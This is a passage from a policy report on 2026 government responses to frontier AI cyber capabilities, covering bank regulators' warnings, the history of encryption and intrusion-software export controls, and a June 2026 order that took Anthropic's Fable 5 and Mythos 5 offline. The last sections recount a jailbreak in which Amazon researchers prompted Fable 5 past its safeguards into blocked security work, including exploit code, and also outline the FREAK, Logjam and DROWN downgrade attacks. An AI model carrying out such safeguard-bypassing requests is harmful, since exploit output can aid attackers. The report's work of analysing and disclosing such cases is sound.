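Other countries' authorities also began by calling meetings. The Bank of Canada discussed the risks with major banks and financial firms on 10 April. India's finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, met banks and government officials on 23 April. The next day, participants at a meeting hosted by Japan's Financial Services Agency agreed to form a working group on the threat. The Bank of England planned to ask bank and insurance executives how they were preparing, and later issued written advice.

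On 15 May the Bank of England, the UK Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) issued a joint statement telling firms to make sure their boards understood the risks, fix more vulnerabilities and fix them faster, manage weaknesses in suppliers' software, prepare to recover quickly from an attack, and consider using automated defences. They said the statement was "not intended to introduce new expectations". Baker McKenzie's *FCA reinforces supervisory expectations for frontier AI* (2026) nevertheless treats it as a clear signal of how the FCA expects firms to apply its existing rules. A bank that ignored the advice could therefore have trouble with its supervisor later.

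The statement went further than the government's own test results supported. It said that current models already exceeded what a skilled practitioner could achieve, but AISI had cautioned that it had not tested Mythos Preview against well-defended systems. The statement should have included the same caveat, since many banks would read it and not the evaluation.

In a letter of 30 April, Australia's banking and insurance regulator, APRA (2026), named Mythos as an example of a model that could increase cyber threats, and told firms to install fixes promptly and close known vulnerabilities. It also warned that it would take stronger supervisory action, and where appropriate pursue enforcement, against firms that failed to manage AI risks in proportion to their size and complexity. The letter applied existing standards without adding new ones. Most of it concerned weaknesses that APRA had found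 in late 2025, before Mythos was public, including boards that relied too heavily on AI vendors' presentations.

### Whether the warning fitted the danger

A warning was a good first response because the advice would have been worth following even if Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. A bank that installs fixes faster is safer from human attackers as well as AI models. Officials could also withdraw or correct a warning without having taken a useful tool away from anyone. They addressed it to executives who could direct money and staff to the problem. But it left those executives less time for other risks, and a hurried fix can break a working system, a danger the UK statement told firms to manage.

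The warning was less useful to banks that could not try the model. Several of the largest American banks, including Goldman Sachs, Citigroup and Bank of America, soon began testing it after Bessent and Powell urged them to. Smaller and foreign banks generally had to judge the danger from Anthropic's claims and their regulators' summaries. The French developer Mistral AI began working on its own model because European banks lacked access. A bank without access could still install fixes that Glasswing partners made to widely used software, but it could not use Mythos Preview to search for flaws in programs it had written itself.

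Carlini and colleagues advised defenders to start with models already on sale, and said that Opus 4.6 had found serious flaws almost everywhere they looked. AISLE's results also suggest that lacking access to Mythos Preview hindered defenders less in finding flaws than it first appeared. It hindered them more in learning which flaws an attacker could exploit, the skill in which Mythos Preview was furthest ahead. A small bank with limited staff especially needs that information because it cannot fix everything at once.

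Officials could have reduced this disadvantage by having a public agency or a shared industry team test common banking software for smaller banks. That would have cost more than a meeting but much less than giving every bank its own access, and it would have given fewer people access to the model. The unauthorised access in April shows that Anthropic had reason to be cautious about adding users quickly.

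### Wider access and what regulators said later

On 2 June, eight weeks after the announcement, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations, adding to the first 50 or so (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The new organisations were in more than 15 countries and in industries such as power, water and healthcare. The countries included Australia, Canada, India and Japan, according to press reports relayed in Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*. Authorities in all four had responded to the announcement in April.

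The expansion still favoured large organisations and their suppliers. Anthropic estimated that, for most of its partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, a scale that few regional banks would reach. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that the company also declined to name the new members, so outsiders could not tell how many were banks. Anthropic expected other developers to have similarly capable models within 6 to 12 months, and a bank that waited eight weeks to test its own systems lost a substantial part of that time.

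Access widened later in the year. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public a week after the expansion. In October it introduced three levels of access that let qualifying security professionals apply to use its most capable models with fewer restrictions. By then organisations no longer had to be Glasswing partners to apply for advanced cyber capabilities, but they still needed Anthropic's approval.

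Australian regulators held nine meetings in June and July with more than 380 organisations, from large banks to mortgage brokers, to check how firms had responded. APRA and ASIC's *Resilience at Frontier AI Speed* (2026) reports that Anthropic's post about Mythos was a "crystallising moment" for many participants, and that boards had become more involved. Some larger firms shared knowledge and resources with smaller ones, which Commonwealth Bank had already promised to do, according to Cyber Daily.

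The regulators were less satisfied with what firms had done since. Participants said the industry was aware of the risks but still had to act on them, and few had AI defences they could control, measure and use widely. APRA and ASIC told firms to agree in advance who could shut down a system during an attack, and to test whether they could recover in time. Flaws had also become easier to find than to repair, and another warning to banks could do little to reduce the backlog of unfixed ones.

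## Export licences for encryption and hacking tools

An export control has the force of law, unlike a warning to banks. The US government used such controls for about fifty years to slow the spread of strong encryption. It later tried to use them against sellers of spyware and, in June 2026, against two AI models. The encryption controls have the longest record of the three, including damage that researchers found 15 years after the government had largely abandoned them.

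### How encryption became a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. After the Second World War, almost all of its users worked for armies, governments or intelligence services. The US government therefore put every kind of encryption on its Munitions List, so nobody could export it without the State Department's approval. Diffie and Landau (2005), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, find this unsurprising for the time but strongly criticise what the policy became. Both worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer maker that stood to gain from looser rules.

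In the 1970s civilians also began working on encryption. IBM researchers developed a cipher that the US government adopted in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES), and academics published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets two people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a key. The government wanted to control this research as it controlled atomic secrets, but it got only a proposal for voluntary review of papers. Export rules gave it much more control, because American companies needed a licence from the State Department, which took advice from the NSA, to sell encryption abroad.

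The Commerce Department ran a separate and gentler system for dual-use goods. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) compares the two:

| | Munitions List (State) | Commerce Control List |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for a decision | None | 120 days |
| Grounds for refusal | Very general, such as the national interest | Specific, such as likely diversion to a prohibited country |
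| Review by a judge | No | Yes |
| Officials must consider whether buyers can get an equivalent abroad | No | Yes |
| Officials must review the listed items periodically | No | Yes |

A munitions licence also had to name the final customer. Software companies often sold through resellers and did not know who that would be.

### What officials feared to lose

The NSA collects foreign communications, and encryption makes them harder to read. At Congress's request, the National Research Council convened sixteen experts to study encryption policy, thirteen of whom received security clearances. After talking to senior officials, they concluded that export controls were meant to delay the spread of strong encryption, which intelligence officials accepted they could not prevent forever. They found that the controls were also meant to help the government learn about commercial products and influence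 them, since companies seeking a licence had to explain in detail what their products could do.

Officials also had reason to fear weak encryption if enough people used it. Diffie and Landau explain that interception equipment has a fraction of a second to select which messages to record. When few people encrypt, encrypted messages stand out and the equipment can store them, but when many do, it can't identify the ones that matter and its disks fill up. A machine that could try every possible 40-bit key in one second would take half a second on average to find the right one, so an agency could use it to open about 170,000 messages a day. That would be enough to follow a few suspects but far too few to search a whole country's traffic.

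### The 40-bit limit

In 1992 the government and industry agreed on a fast export route for mass-market software. A product could move to the Commerce Department's licensing system if it used one of two approved ciphers, both trade secrets of RSA Data Security, with a key of no more than 40 bits.

A key is a string of bits, each of them 0 or 1, so a 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. If the cipher is well designed, an attacker can do little better than try them all. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys to try. DES used 56 bits, and finding a DES key therefore took

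2⁵⁶ / 2⁴⁰ = 2¹⁶ = 65,536

times as much work as finding a 40-bit one.

Outsiders soon showed how little protection 40-bit keys gave. In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, at the French research institute INRIA, used about 120 workstations and a few larger computers to break a 40-bit message in 8 days. In January 1996 an undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) also broke one in 8 days, using a single $83,000 graphics computer. The student's machine tried about 830,000 keys a second and would have needed 15 days to try every 40-bit key. At that speed, trying every 56-bit key would take about 2,700 years. A group of leading cryptographers concluded in 1996 that 40-bit keys gave "virtually no protection" against attacks that try every possible key, according to Government Executive's *Keys to the Code* (1997). The Business Software Alliance, which published the group's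 findings, represented companies that wanted looser rules, but the student's result supports the group's conclusion.

The National Research Council found no analysis behind the choice of 40 bits and thought it was most likely a political compromise. It satisfied neither side very well, because 40-bit encryption was too weak to protect a company's product plans but strong enough to obstruct mass interception if many people adopted it.

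Officials made exceptions for some legitimate users. Products made only for banking could use keys of any length, because the government wanted the world's financial system to be secure. American-controlled companies could usually get licences to use strong encryption in their own foreign offices. But one multinational had customer support offices in China that belonged to a Chinese company, and the rules at the time made it difficult to install encryption there. Intruders broke in and apparently copied its computer files, and encryption would have limited the damage.

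### What the delay achieved and what it cost

The government had a better case for the controls than its critics usually admitted. The National Research Council found that they had slowed the use of encryption worldwide. Over half of the world's information technology sales came from the United States, and few foreign companies sold ordinary software with encryption built in. A study by the Commerce Department and the NSA, released in January 1996, found no general-purpose foreign software with built-in encryption.

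Critics answered with a survey by Trusted Information Systems, which had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996. But when the National Research Council's experts read the brochures and manuals for some of the foreign products, they found serious weaknesses. One British product accepted a one-character key. Most of the downloadable products were also separate security programs, which people use less often than encryption built into software they already have.

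Export controls gave intelligence agencies more time in which much of the traffic they intercepted remained readable. Diffie and Landau judge that the policy succeeded for forty of its fifty years. The gain was probably largest against smaller governments and organisations that bought their software off the shelf, since the major powers built their own ciphers. Nobody outside the government can say how much the intelligence was worth. The controls don't fully explain why encryption spread slowly, because few Americans used it either, though no law limited what they could buy.

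Export rules did, however, weaken the encryption that American companies chose to sell at home. About half of their sales were abroad, and maintaining two versions of a product was expensive. Netscape offered a 40-bit version of its web browser for download and a much stronger one in shops. Most Americans used the weaker one because it was easier to get. Microsoft shipped a version of Windows with 40-bit encryption worldwide and let domestic customers replace it, but the National Research Council expected that many would not. Even the FBI told the experts that export controls may have slowed sales of encryption inside the United States.

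Some of the burden on companies came from delay and uncertainty. One company asked to use its own software to communicate with its foreign offices. Its government contacts called approval a formality, but it was still waiting more than a year later. To avoid the licensing process, another company removed all encryption from a product, including user identity checks that the rules allowed.

### PGP, Clipper and Bernstein

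In the early 1990s Philip Zimmermann wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), an email encryption program with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. A federal grand jury in San Jose investigated for more than a year, and the case then ended without explanation. MIT Press had meanwhile published the program's source code as a book, in a typeface that computers could easily scan. The government did not challenge the book, so anyone could mail the program abroad on paper even though exporting it on a disk was restricted.

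In 1993 the government also proposed replacing DES with Clipper, a system with an 80-bit cipher. Its keys would take about 17 million times as much work to find as DES's 56-bit keys. Federal agencies would hold a copy of every Clipper key, split into parts, so that the government could still read messages. In principle this was a more precise measure than the 40-bit limit, which helped thieves as much as spies. But very few people wanted Clipper, and foreign customers in particular had little reason to buy encryption that the US government could unlock.

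The third challenge was a lawsuit by Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, who wanted to publish the code of a new encryption method online. He argued that requiring a licence violated his right to free speech. He won in the district court and again in the federal appeals court in 1999, in *Bernstein v. United States*. The appeals court then withdrew its opinion so that a larger panel of judges could hear the case. According to Diffie and Landau, that hearing never took place, because the government issued new rules and persuaded the court that there was nothing left to decide. The case put pressure on officials, who feared that the Supreme Court would strike down the controls on source code, but it left the constitutional question open.

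### The retreat from 1996 to 2000

The National Research Council concluded in its report that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm, and that companies should be able to export DES products easily. Many opponents of the controls had expected the council to support the government, since its experts included many former officials.

Late in 1996 the government transferred control of most commercial encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department. Some of the State Department's staff moved too, and Diffie and Landau recall a feeling that the controls would change more in form than in substance. For two years, companies could export DES products fairly freely if they promised to develop "key recovery", a new name for systems that kept a spare key.

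By then 56 bits was becoming too short as well. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found a DES key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000 to build. Two months later the government relaxed its rules for 56-bit products and dropped much of what it had asked for on key recovery. Customers around the world already wanted 128 bits, and few saw any reason to accept weaker keys when stronger ones cost almost nothing extra to use.

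Congress was also moving to loosen the controls, and in 1999 a bill to do so passed all five House committees that had to consider it. Before the full House could vote, the administration announced that it would make similar changes, which let it keep control of the rules. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, exporters would be able to sell encryption of any key length, after a technical review, to most customers outside countries the US considered sponsors of terrorism.

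The regulations followed on 14 January 2000. They put much less weight on key length and much more on the product and its buyer. A company could ship a widely sold retail product if the government raised no objection within 30 days. Products for large communications networks faced tighter rules, especially when the customer was a foreign government. Programmers who published free source code online only had to notify the Commerce Department. Diffie and Landau call the regulations a clever compromise, because American intelligence most wanted to listen to national communication networks.

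Several pressures had changed the policy. Internet commerce needed encryption. Free software had many authors in many countries, so there was often no manufacturer to regulate. The US military also wanted to buy ordinary commercial software, but the export rules discouraged companies from making it secure enough. In June 2000 the European Union lifted its controls on encryption exports among its members and close partners, and the United States relaxed its rules again a month later to match.

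### The weak ciphers that stayed behind

By 2000, engineers had built the export limits into the software that protects the web. When a browser opens a secure (HTTPS) connection, it sends the website's server a list of ciphers it can use, and the server picks one. The 1990s standards for this exchange, SSL and its successor TLS, included deliberately weak "export" ciphers so that products sold abroad could comply with US law. Some used 40-bit keys for the messages. Others used 512-bit public keys, which are also weak because public-key systems need much longer keys for the same protection.

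Fifteen years later, attackers could still make modern software use these ciphers. Researchers at INRIA and elsewhere announced the first such attack, FREAK, on 3 March 2015. The attacker must be able to alter the traffic between a browser and a website, for example by running a public wireless network. The attacker changes the browser's request so that it asks for an export cipher. The server replies with a 512-bit key, and because of a bug the browser accepts it, although it never asked for a weak one. By then, breaking a key of that size cost about $100, according to *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* (Adrian, 2016). An attacker who broke the key could impersonate the website.

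The second attack, Logjam, used a flaw in the TLS standard. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019; first published in 2015) examines servers that use a large prime number to agree on a key. A server signs the prime it sends, but the signature doesn't show whether the prime is for an export cipher, so the browser can't tell that an attacker has switched ciphers. Most of the work of breaking such a connection depends only on the prime. The researchers spent a week on calculations for each of the two most common 512-bit primes, and could then break a connection in about 70 seconds. Of the popular sites that were vulnerable, 92% used one of those two primes. One of the primes was built into many versions of Apache, a widely used web server program.

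*DROWN* (Aviram, Schinzel and colleagues, 2016) describes an attack that used an even older standard, SSLv2. SSLv2 was in real use for only about a year, in 1995, but many servers still accepted it. An attacker who had recorded a modern connection could send the server thousands of specially made SSLv2 requests and use its responses to decrypt the recording. The attack took under 8 hours and $440 of rented computing. A website whose own server refused SSLv2 could still be vulnerable if another machine, such as the company's mail server, used the same key and accepted SSLv2. According to Adrian's figures, 17% of HTTPS servers accepted SSLv2, but about twice as many were vulnerable.

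The studies measured these shares when they disclosed each attack or shortly before:

| Attack | All HTTPS servers | Servers with certificates that browsers trust | Secure sites among the million most popular domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| FREAK (2015) | 26.3% | 36.7% | 9.6% |
| Logjam (2015) | Not reported | 3.4% | 8.4% |
| DROWN (2016) | 33% | 22% | 25% |

The FREAK figures come from Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015), who scanned the internet every day. For Logjam, Adrian and colleagues also give a figure of 4.9% for trusted servers that supported the weak cipher, without explaining the difference from 3.4%. The DROWN figure for popular domains is from Adrian's slides and counts only sites with trusted certificates. The shares overlap, so adding them would be misleading. They count servers that an attacker could have exploited, not actual attacks. A FREAK attack also required the visitor's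 browser to be vulnerable.

Repealing the rule in 2000 ended the need to offer weak ciphers but gave nobody a reason to remove them. The usual advice to server operators was to support every cipher, in case a customer had an old browser. Removing a weak cipher might lose a sale, while keeping it seemed harmless because a modern browser would choose a stronger one. Many operators probably never made a decision, because the weak ciphers came with their software. Adrian told Threatpost (2016) that even the researchers were surprised at first, because they had not thought anyone still supported export ciphers.

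After FREAK was disclosed, the share of servers with trusted certificates that were vulnerable to it fell from 36.7% to 6.5% in a week. The share of all HTTPS servers vulnerable to DROWN fell more slowly, from 33% to 28% in nearly four weeks.

Export rules were only partly to blame for FREAK and DROWN. Browser makers introduced the bug behind FREAK, and DROWN also relied on other flaws in SSLv2 and on companies reusing keys. But Adrian argues that FREAK would not have existed if the government had lifted the rules before engineers wrote SSL version 3 in 1996. He also points out that internet traffic constantly crosses borders, so nobody can reliably give foreigners one kind of encryption and Americans another.

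### Controls on "intrusion software"

The next attempt to license dangerous software was aimed at tools for breaking into phones and computers. Some companies sell these tools to governments, which may use them against journalists or political opponents. In December 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 41 countries that agree on common lists of goods to control, added such tools to its dual-use list. Each member then had to write the change into its own rules.

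The agreed definition of "intrusion software" covered software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's protections. The software also had to extract or change data, or alter a program's normal running so that the program carried out instructions from outside. The definition excluded debuggers, reverse-engineering tools and a few other products.

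The Wassenaar Arrangement's definition of intrusion software fits spyware well, but it also fits most serious exploits, including those that researchers write to prove that a flaw is real. The Arrangement controlled the systems used to create, deliver or operate intrusion software and the technology required to develop it, but not the software itself. In export law, "technology" includes technical information, so an explanation of how to build an exploit could need a licence.

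The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), a proposal published in May, listed proprietary research on computer vulnerabilities as controlled technology and products for penetration testing as controlled systems. In penetration testing, a company pays experts to attack its own network. Exporters would need a licence for every country except Canada. The Bureau would look favourably on some applications, including those for American companies' subsidiaries in most countries. It would normally refuse licences for products that included or supported "zero-day" exploits, which use flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about or has not fixed.

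A researcher in Texas might find a flaw in a German company's software and write an exploit to demonstrate it. The company would need to know how the exploit works to repair the flaw properly. Under the proposal, the researcher could have needed a licence to email that explanation to Germany, or to discuss it with a foreign colleague in the same office. Export rules generally exempt published information, so the researcher might have avoided the licence requirement by publishing the explanation, which attackers could then read too. The proposal would therefore have discouraged coordinated disclosure and encouraged publication, which is more dangerous.

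The Bureau said that it did not know how the rule would affect business, and it specifically asked whether legitimate vulnerability research would suffer. It received almost 300 comments. Many commenters said that the definitions were too broad and technically inaccurate, that licensing would burden ordinary security work, and that the control on technology could cripple research. Members of Congress also objected.

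The US government could have tried to write better exceptions into its own rule, but the trouble began with the international text. It went back to the Wassenaar Arrangement in 2016 and 2017 and renegotiated. The Arrangement published three main changes in December 2017:

- The entries for equipment and software now referred to "command and control", which fits a system for running spyware on other people's devices better than it fits a testing tool.
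- The control on technology no longer covered information that people exchange to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident.
- Products limited to providing basic software updates were exempt.

The second change allowed the researcher in Texas to explain the exploit to the German company without a licence. Unlike the original definition, the revised rule depended on why people were sharing the information.

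The United States adopted the revised controls in October 2021, almost eight years after the original agreement. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021) covers intrusion-software systems, related technology and some equipment for monitoring internet traffic. It also creates a broad exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, under which most sales need no individual licence. The exception does not apply to Cuba or to countries the US considers sponsors of terrorism. It also generally excludes government customers in a longer list of countries of concern, and many private customers in countries that are under US arms embargoes or raise national security concerns.

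An exporter also loses the exception for any sale where it knows, or has reason to know, that the buyer will use the product on a computer system without the owner's permission. This condition comes much closer to the original target of surveillance. The press release announcing the rule was titled *Commerce Tightens Export Controls on Items Used in Surveillance of Private Citizens* (2021). The exemptions for disclosure and incident response apply regardless of recipient, although the Bureau can request information to check for abuse.

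Security companies still have to work out which customers count as government bodies and which countries are on each list. This takes considerable work for a small firm, but far less than applying for a licence to send a bug report.

### Why the rules missed their targets

Under the law on munitions, officials could block an export they judged unwise even when the buyer could easily get the same thing elsewhere. This mattered little in 1950, when the United States accounted for about half of the world economy. By the late 1990s, a foreign programmer could add encryption to an American operating system that lacked it. To judge whether a ban would work, officials would have needed to keep checking whether buyers could get something as good and as convenient from another source, which a count of foreign products does not show. Spyware raises the same problem because the Wassenaar Arrangement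 binds only its members, and each member decides how to apply the lists.

Both rules also defined the items they controlled by how those items worked. Diffie and Landau note that a cipher strong enough for a billion-dollar bank transfer looks the same as one strong enough for a top-secret message. An exploit likewise looks the same whatever its intended use. The exceptions that worked best, for banks in the 1990s and for vulnerability disclosure in 2017, depended on the user or the purpose. But a dishonest buyer can lie about the purpose, so rules based on use catch careless exporters more easily than determined spies.

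Neither the 40-bit limit nor the original intrusion-software entry was set to expire unless officials renewed it. A fixed key length needs an expiry date more than most rules do. If computers double in speed every two years, a 40-bit key in 1998 gives only as much protection as a 37-bit key did in 1992. The Munitions List did not require periodic reviews that would have forced officials to notice this decline. The intrusion-software proposal fared better because the Bureau asked for comments before the rule took effect and was willing to abandon its draft.

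A review date in the regulations would not have removed the export ciphers from web servers. That would have required an expiry date in the SSL and TLS standards, after which browsers and servers would refuse to use the ciphers.

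## Ordering a released model offline: Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Companies exported encryption software as copies, which nobody could recall once they had left the country. Claude Fable 5 stays on the servers that run it, and customers use it over the internet. The Commerce Department could therefore cut off existing users when it applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. Anthropic switched off both models less than five hours after the order arrived.

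| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to trusted partners |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive tells officials about a way past Fable 5's safeguards |
| 12 June | Commerce requires a licence for access by any foreign national, and Anthropic disables both models for everyone |
| 26 June | Commerce lets selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
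| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access |

### From a test at Amazon to a letter from Commerce

Some officials already distrusted Anthropic when it released Fable 5. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the administration had approved 111 organisations, many of them abroad, for access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China, and Anthropic cut off the company's access when the government asked. The NSA was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out.

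The release should not have surprised the government. A source close to Anthropic said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the company had given notice of the date several times and heard no objection. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), Anthropic says that the government explicitly approved the release. An administration official complained in the same article that Anthropic had released the model knowing a jailbreak could happen. But Anthropic had said publicly at launch that it could not rule out jailbreaks, so officials could have known this too.

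Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. Soon after the release, its researchers found a way to prompt Fable 5 to do some security work that its safeguards normally block, and Amazon promptly told Anthropic. Accounts differ on how the White House heard. Herrera and Nolan's sources say that Andy Jassy brought it up on 11 June during a call about something else, and that officials encouraged him to tell Scott Bessent. In *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026), a person familiar with Amazon's discussions says that Amazon was answering the administration's request for feedback. Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every leading developer's models. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

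On the morning of 12 June the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, discussed the matter with Bessent, national cyber director Sean Cairncross and others. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that they had consulted the NSA about Amazon's findings and felt they had "proof". At about 1 p.m. in Washington the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat but giving no details, according to a source at the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had three calls with officials. He argued that such a specific bypass was less dangerous than one that removed every safeguard, but did not persuade them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. both models were offline.

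### How an "is informed" letter works

The Commerce Department usually controls a product by adding it to a public list, and it may ask for comments first, as it did with intrusion software. An "is informed" letter avoids that delay. The Bureau of Industry and Security privately notifies one company that it now needs a licence for certain exports, and the requirement applies immediately. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. The department has often followed them with a broader public rule.

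The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but they do not have to approve an "is informed" letter. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau, told a House committee that the June letter had not gone through interagency review, according to S&P Global (2026).

Lutnick cited two legal provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes:

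- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets the Bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users, or serve military-intelligence purposes, in countries of concern such as China and Russia.
- Section 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

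The letter applied to people inside the United States through the deemed-export rule. That rule treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A foreign person is, roughly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident.

Lutnick required a licence for exports of every kind "until further notice" and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times (2026). Anthropic could have blocked users outside the United States, but a French engineer working in San Francisco on a temporary visa, for example, would still have had access, and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The order therefore ended the service for Americans too, although it formally left them free to use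 Fable 5. Reddie (2026) notes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose for Anthropic. Even so, guessing customers' nationalities would have exposed the company to prosecution.

### Whether using a model is an export

Commerce had never before treated access to an AI model as an export. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) asks whether the government was trying to control the model's weights, its answers or access to it. Export law fits the weights best, because they are the technology itself. But ordinary customers never receive them, so controlling the weights would affect only Anthropic's foreign employees.

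A dangerous answer might also count as technology, since the regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use other controlled items. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that Lutnick's letter named the two models but did not mention their answers. Lutnick also did not identify any controlled items that the models would help someone make.

If the order controlled access, it contradicted advisory opinions the Bureau issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, which said that letting customers use software remotely, without giving them its code, is not an export. Companies have relied on those opinions ever since, and the Bureau still has them on its website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access from abroad. Mayer Brown sees the bill as evidence that the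 Bureau does not yet have this power. The bill is suggestive but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a law simply to settle a doubt.

Commerce's best reply is probably that access can lead to possession. In distillation, someone sends a model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train another model. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, of doing this. The *Harvard Law Review* essay compares distillation to working out a program's source code from the version that a computer runs. That is also laborious but possible, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover the version that a computer runs. The comparison is less convincing if distillation is much easier. Even then, limiting how many questions each customer can ask would address the danger more directly than banning all questions.

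Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser, thought the letter was so badly drafted that it might not restrict ordinary online access, according to Gizmodo. If so, Anthropic shut out most of its users to comply with a rule that did not cover them. Given the penalties, the company could hardly have tested that reading by keeping the models online.

The section on military intelligence also fits the order poorly. It concerns users and uses in a limited set of countries, while the order covered foreign nationals from everywhere, including Canadian programmers and British banks. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for imposing a worldwide licence requirement on that basis. The risk that a Chinese intelligence officer would claim to be Canadian, which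 the government could cite, is a reason to check who customers are. Anthropic could have done that much more easily for a few hundred organisations than for the general public.

Four members of Congress wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to ask whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that section 4817 requires before identifying an emerging technology. Kessler later said that "is informed" letters do not necessarily go through the same interagency process as licences. He was describing the Bureau's usual practice with such letters, but the members had asked about a statutory requirement.

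The order might also have violated the right to free speech, as Daniel Bernstein had argued the encryption rules did. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court to strike the order down, arguing in part that it went beyond what Congress had authorised. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which left the central question about remote access unanswered.

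### Two accounts of the bypass

David Sacks, a White House technology adviser and former AI czar, gave the government's version on X the day after the order. He said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way through the safeguards that separate Fable 5 from the full cyber capabilities of Mythos. According to Sacks, officials asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports that, in Sacks's account, the government then acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the order once Anthropic had fixed the flaw. Sacks considered a bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon plainly serious.

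Officials also had reasons involving foreign access to the models. Lutnick mentioned in the letter the risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy them, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports, citing one person familiar with the matter, that the White House also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak.

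In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic described the bypass as narrow. It said the demonstration it had reviewed identified a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without any bypass. A source close to Anthropic denied to Axios that the company had refused to resolve the issue. Both sides agree that Anthropic left Fable 5 online when officials asked it to take the model down, but disagree about whether it was willing to fix the flaw.

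On 30 June, Anthropic reported that in one case Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability, which its first statement had not mentioned. This may have been what worried officials most. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, said in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) that the White House seemed alarmed by the model's ability to produce such demonstrations. Attackers can use them as a blueprint, but defenders also use them to understand what to fix. Stamos said that only the Mythos models could turn a demonstration into a complete attack without human help.

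Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security. She told Axios that the researchers had found vulnerabilities by asking the sort of questions defenders normally ask, and that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to the report.

### What the comparison tests showed

Anthropic gave other models the tasks from Amazon's report to find out whether Fable 5 had done anything unusual. Anthropic published these results on the day the controls ended:

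| Task | Models that matched Fable 5 |
|---|---|
| Identify the vulnerabilities in the report | Many less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 |
| Demonstrate how to exploit the one vulnerability | Every model tested: Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8; GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5; Kimi K2.7 |

If these results are right, the examples in the report gave attackers almost no added capability. Even Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, produced the demonstration. Anthropic ran the tests itself and badly needed this result. Security experts gave it some outside support in an open letter, which said that GPT-5.5, Kimi and older Claude models could do what Fable 5 had done. Moussouris, who had read Amazon's report, signed the letter.

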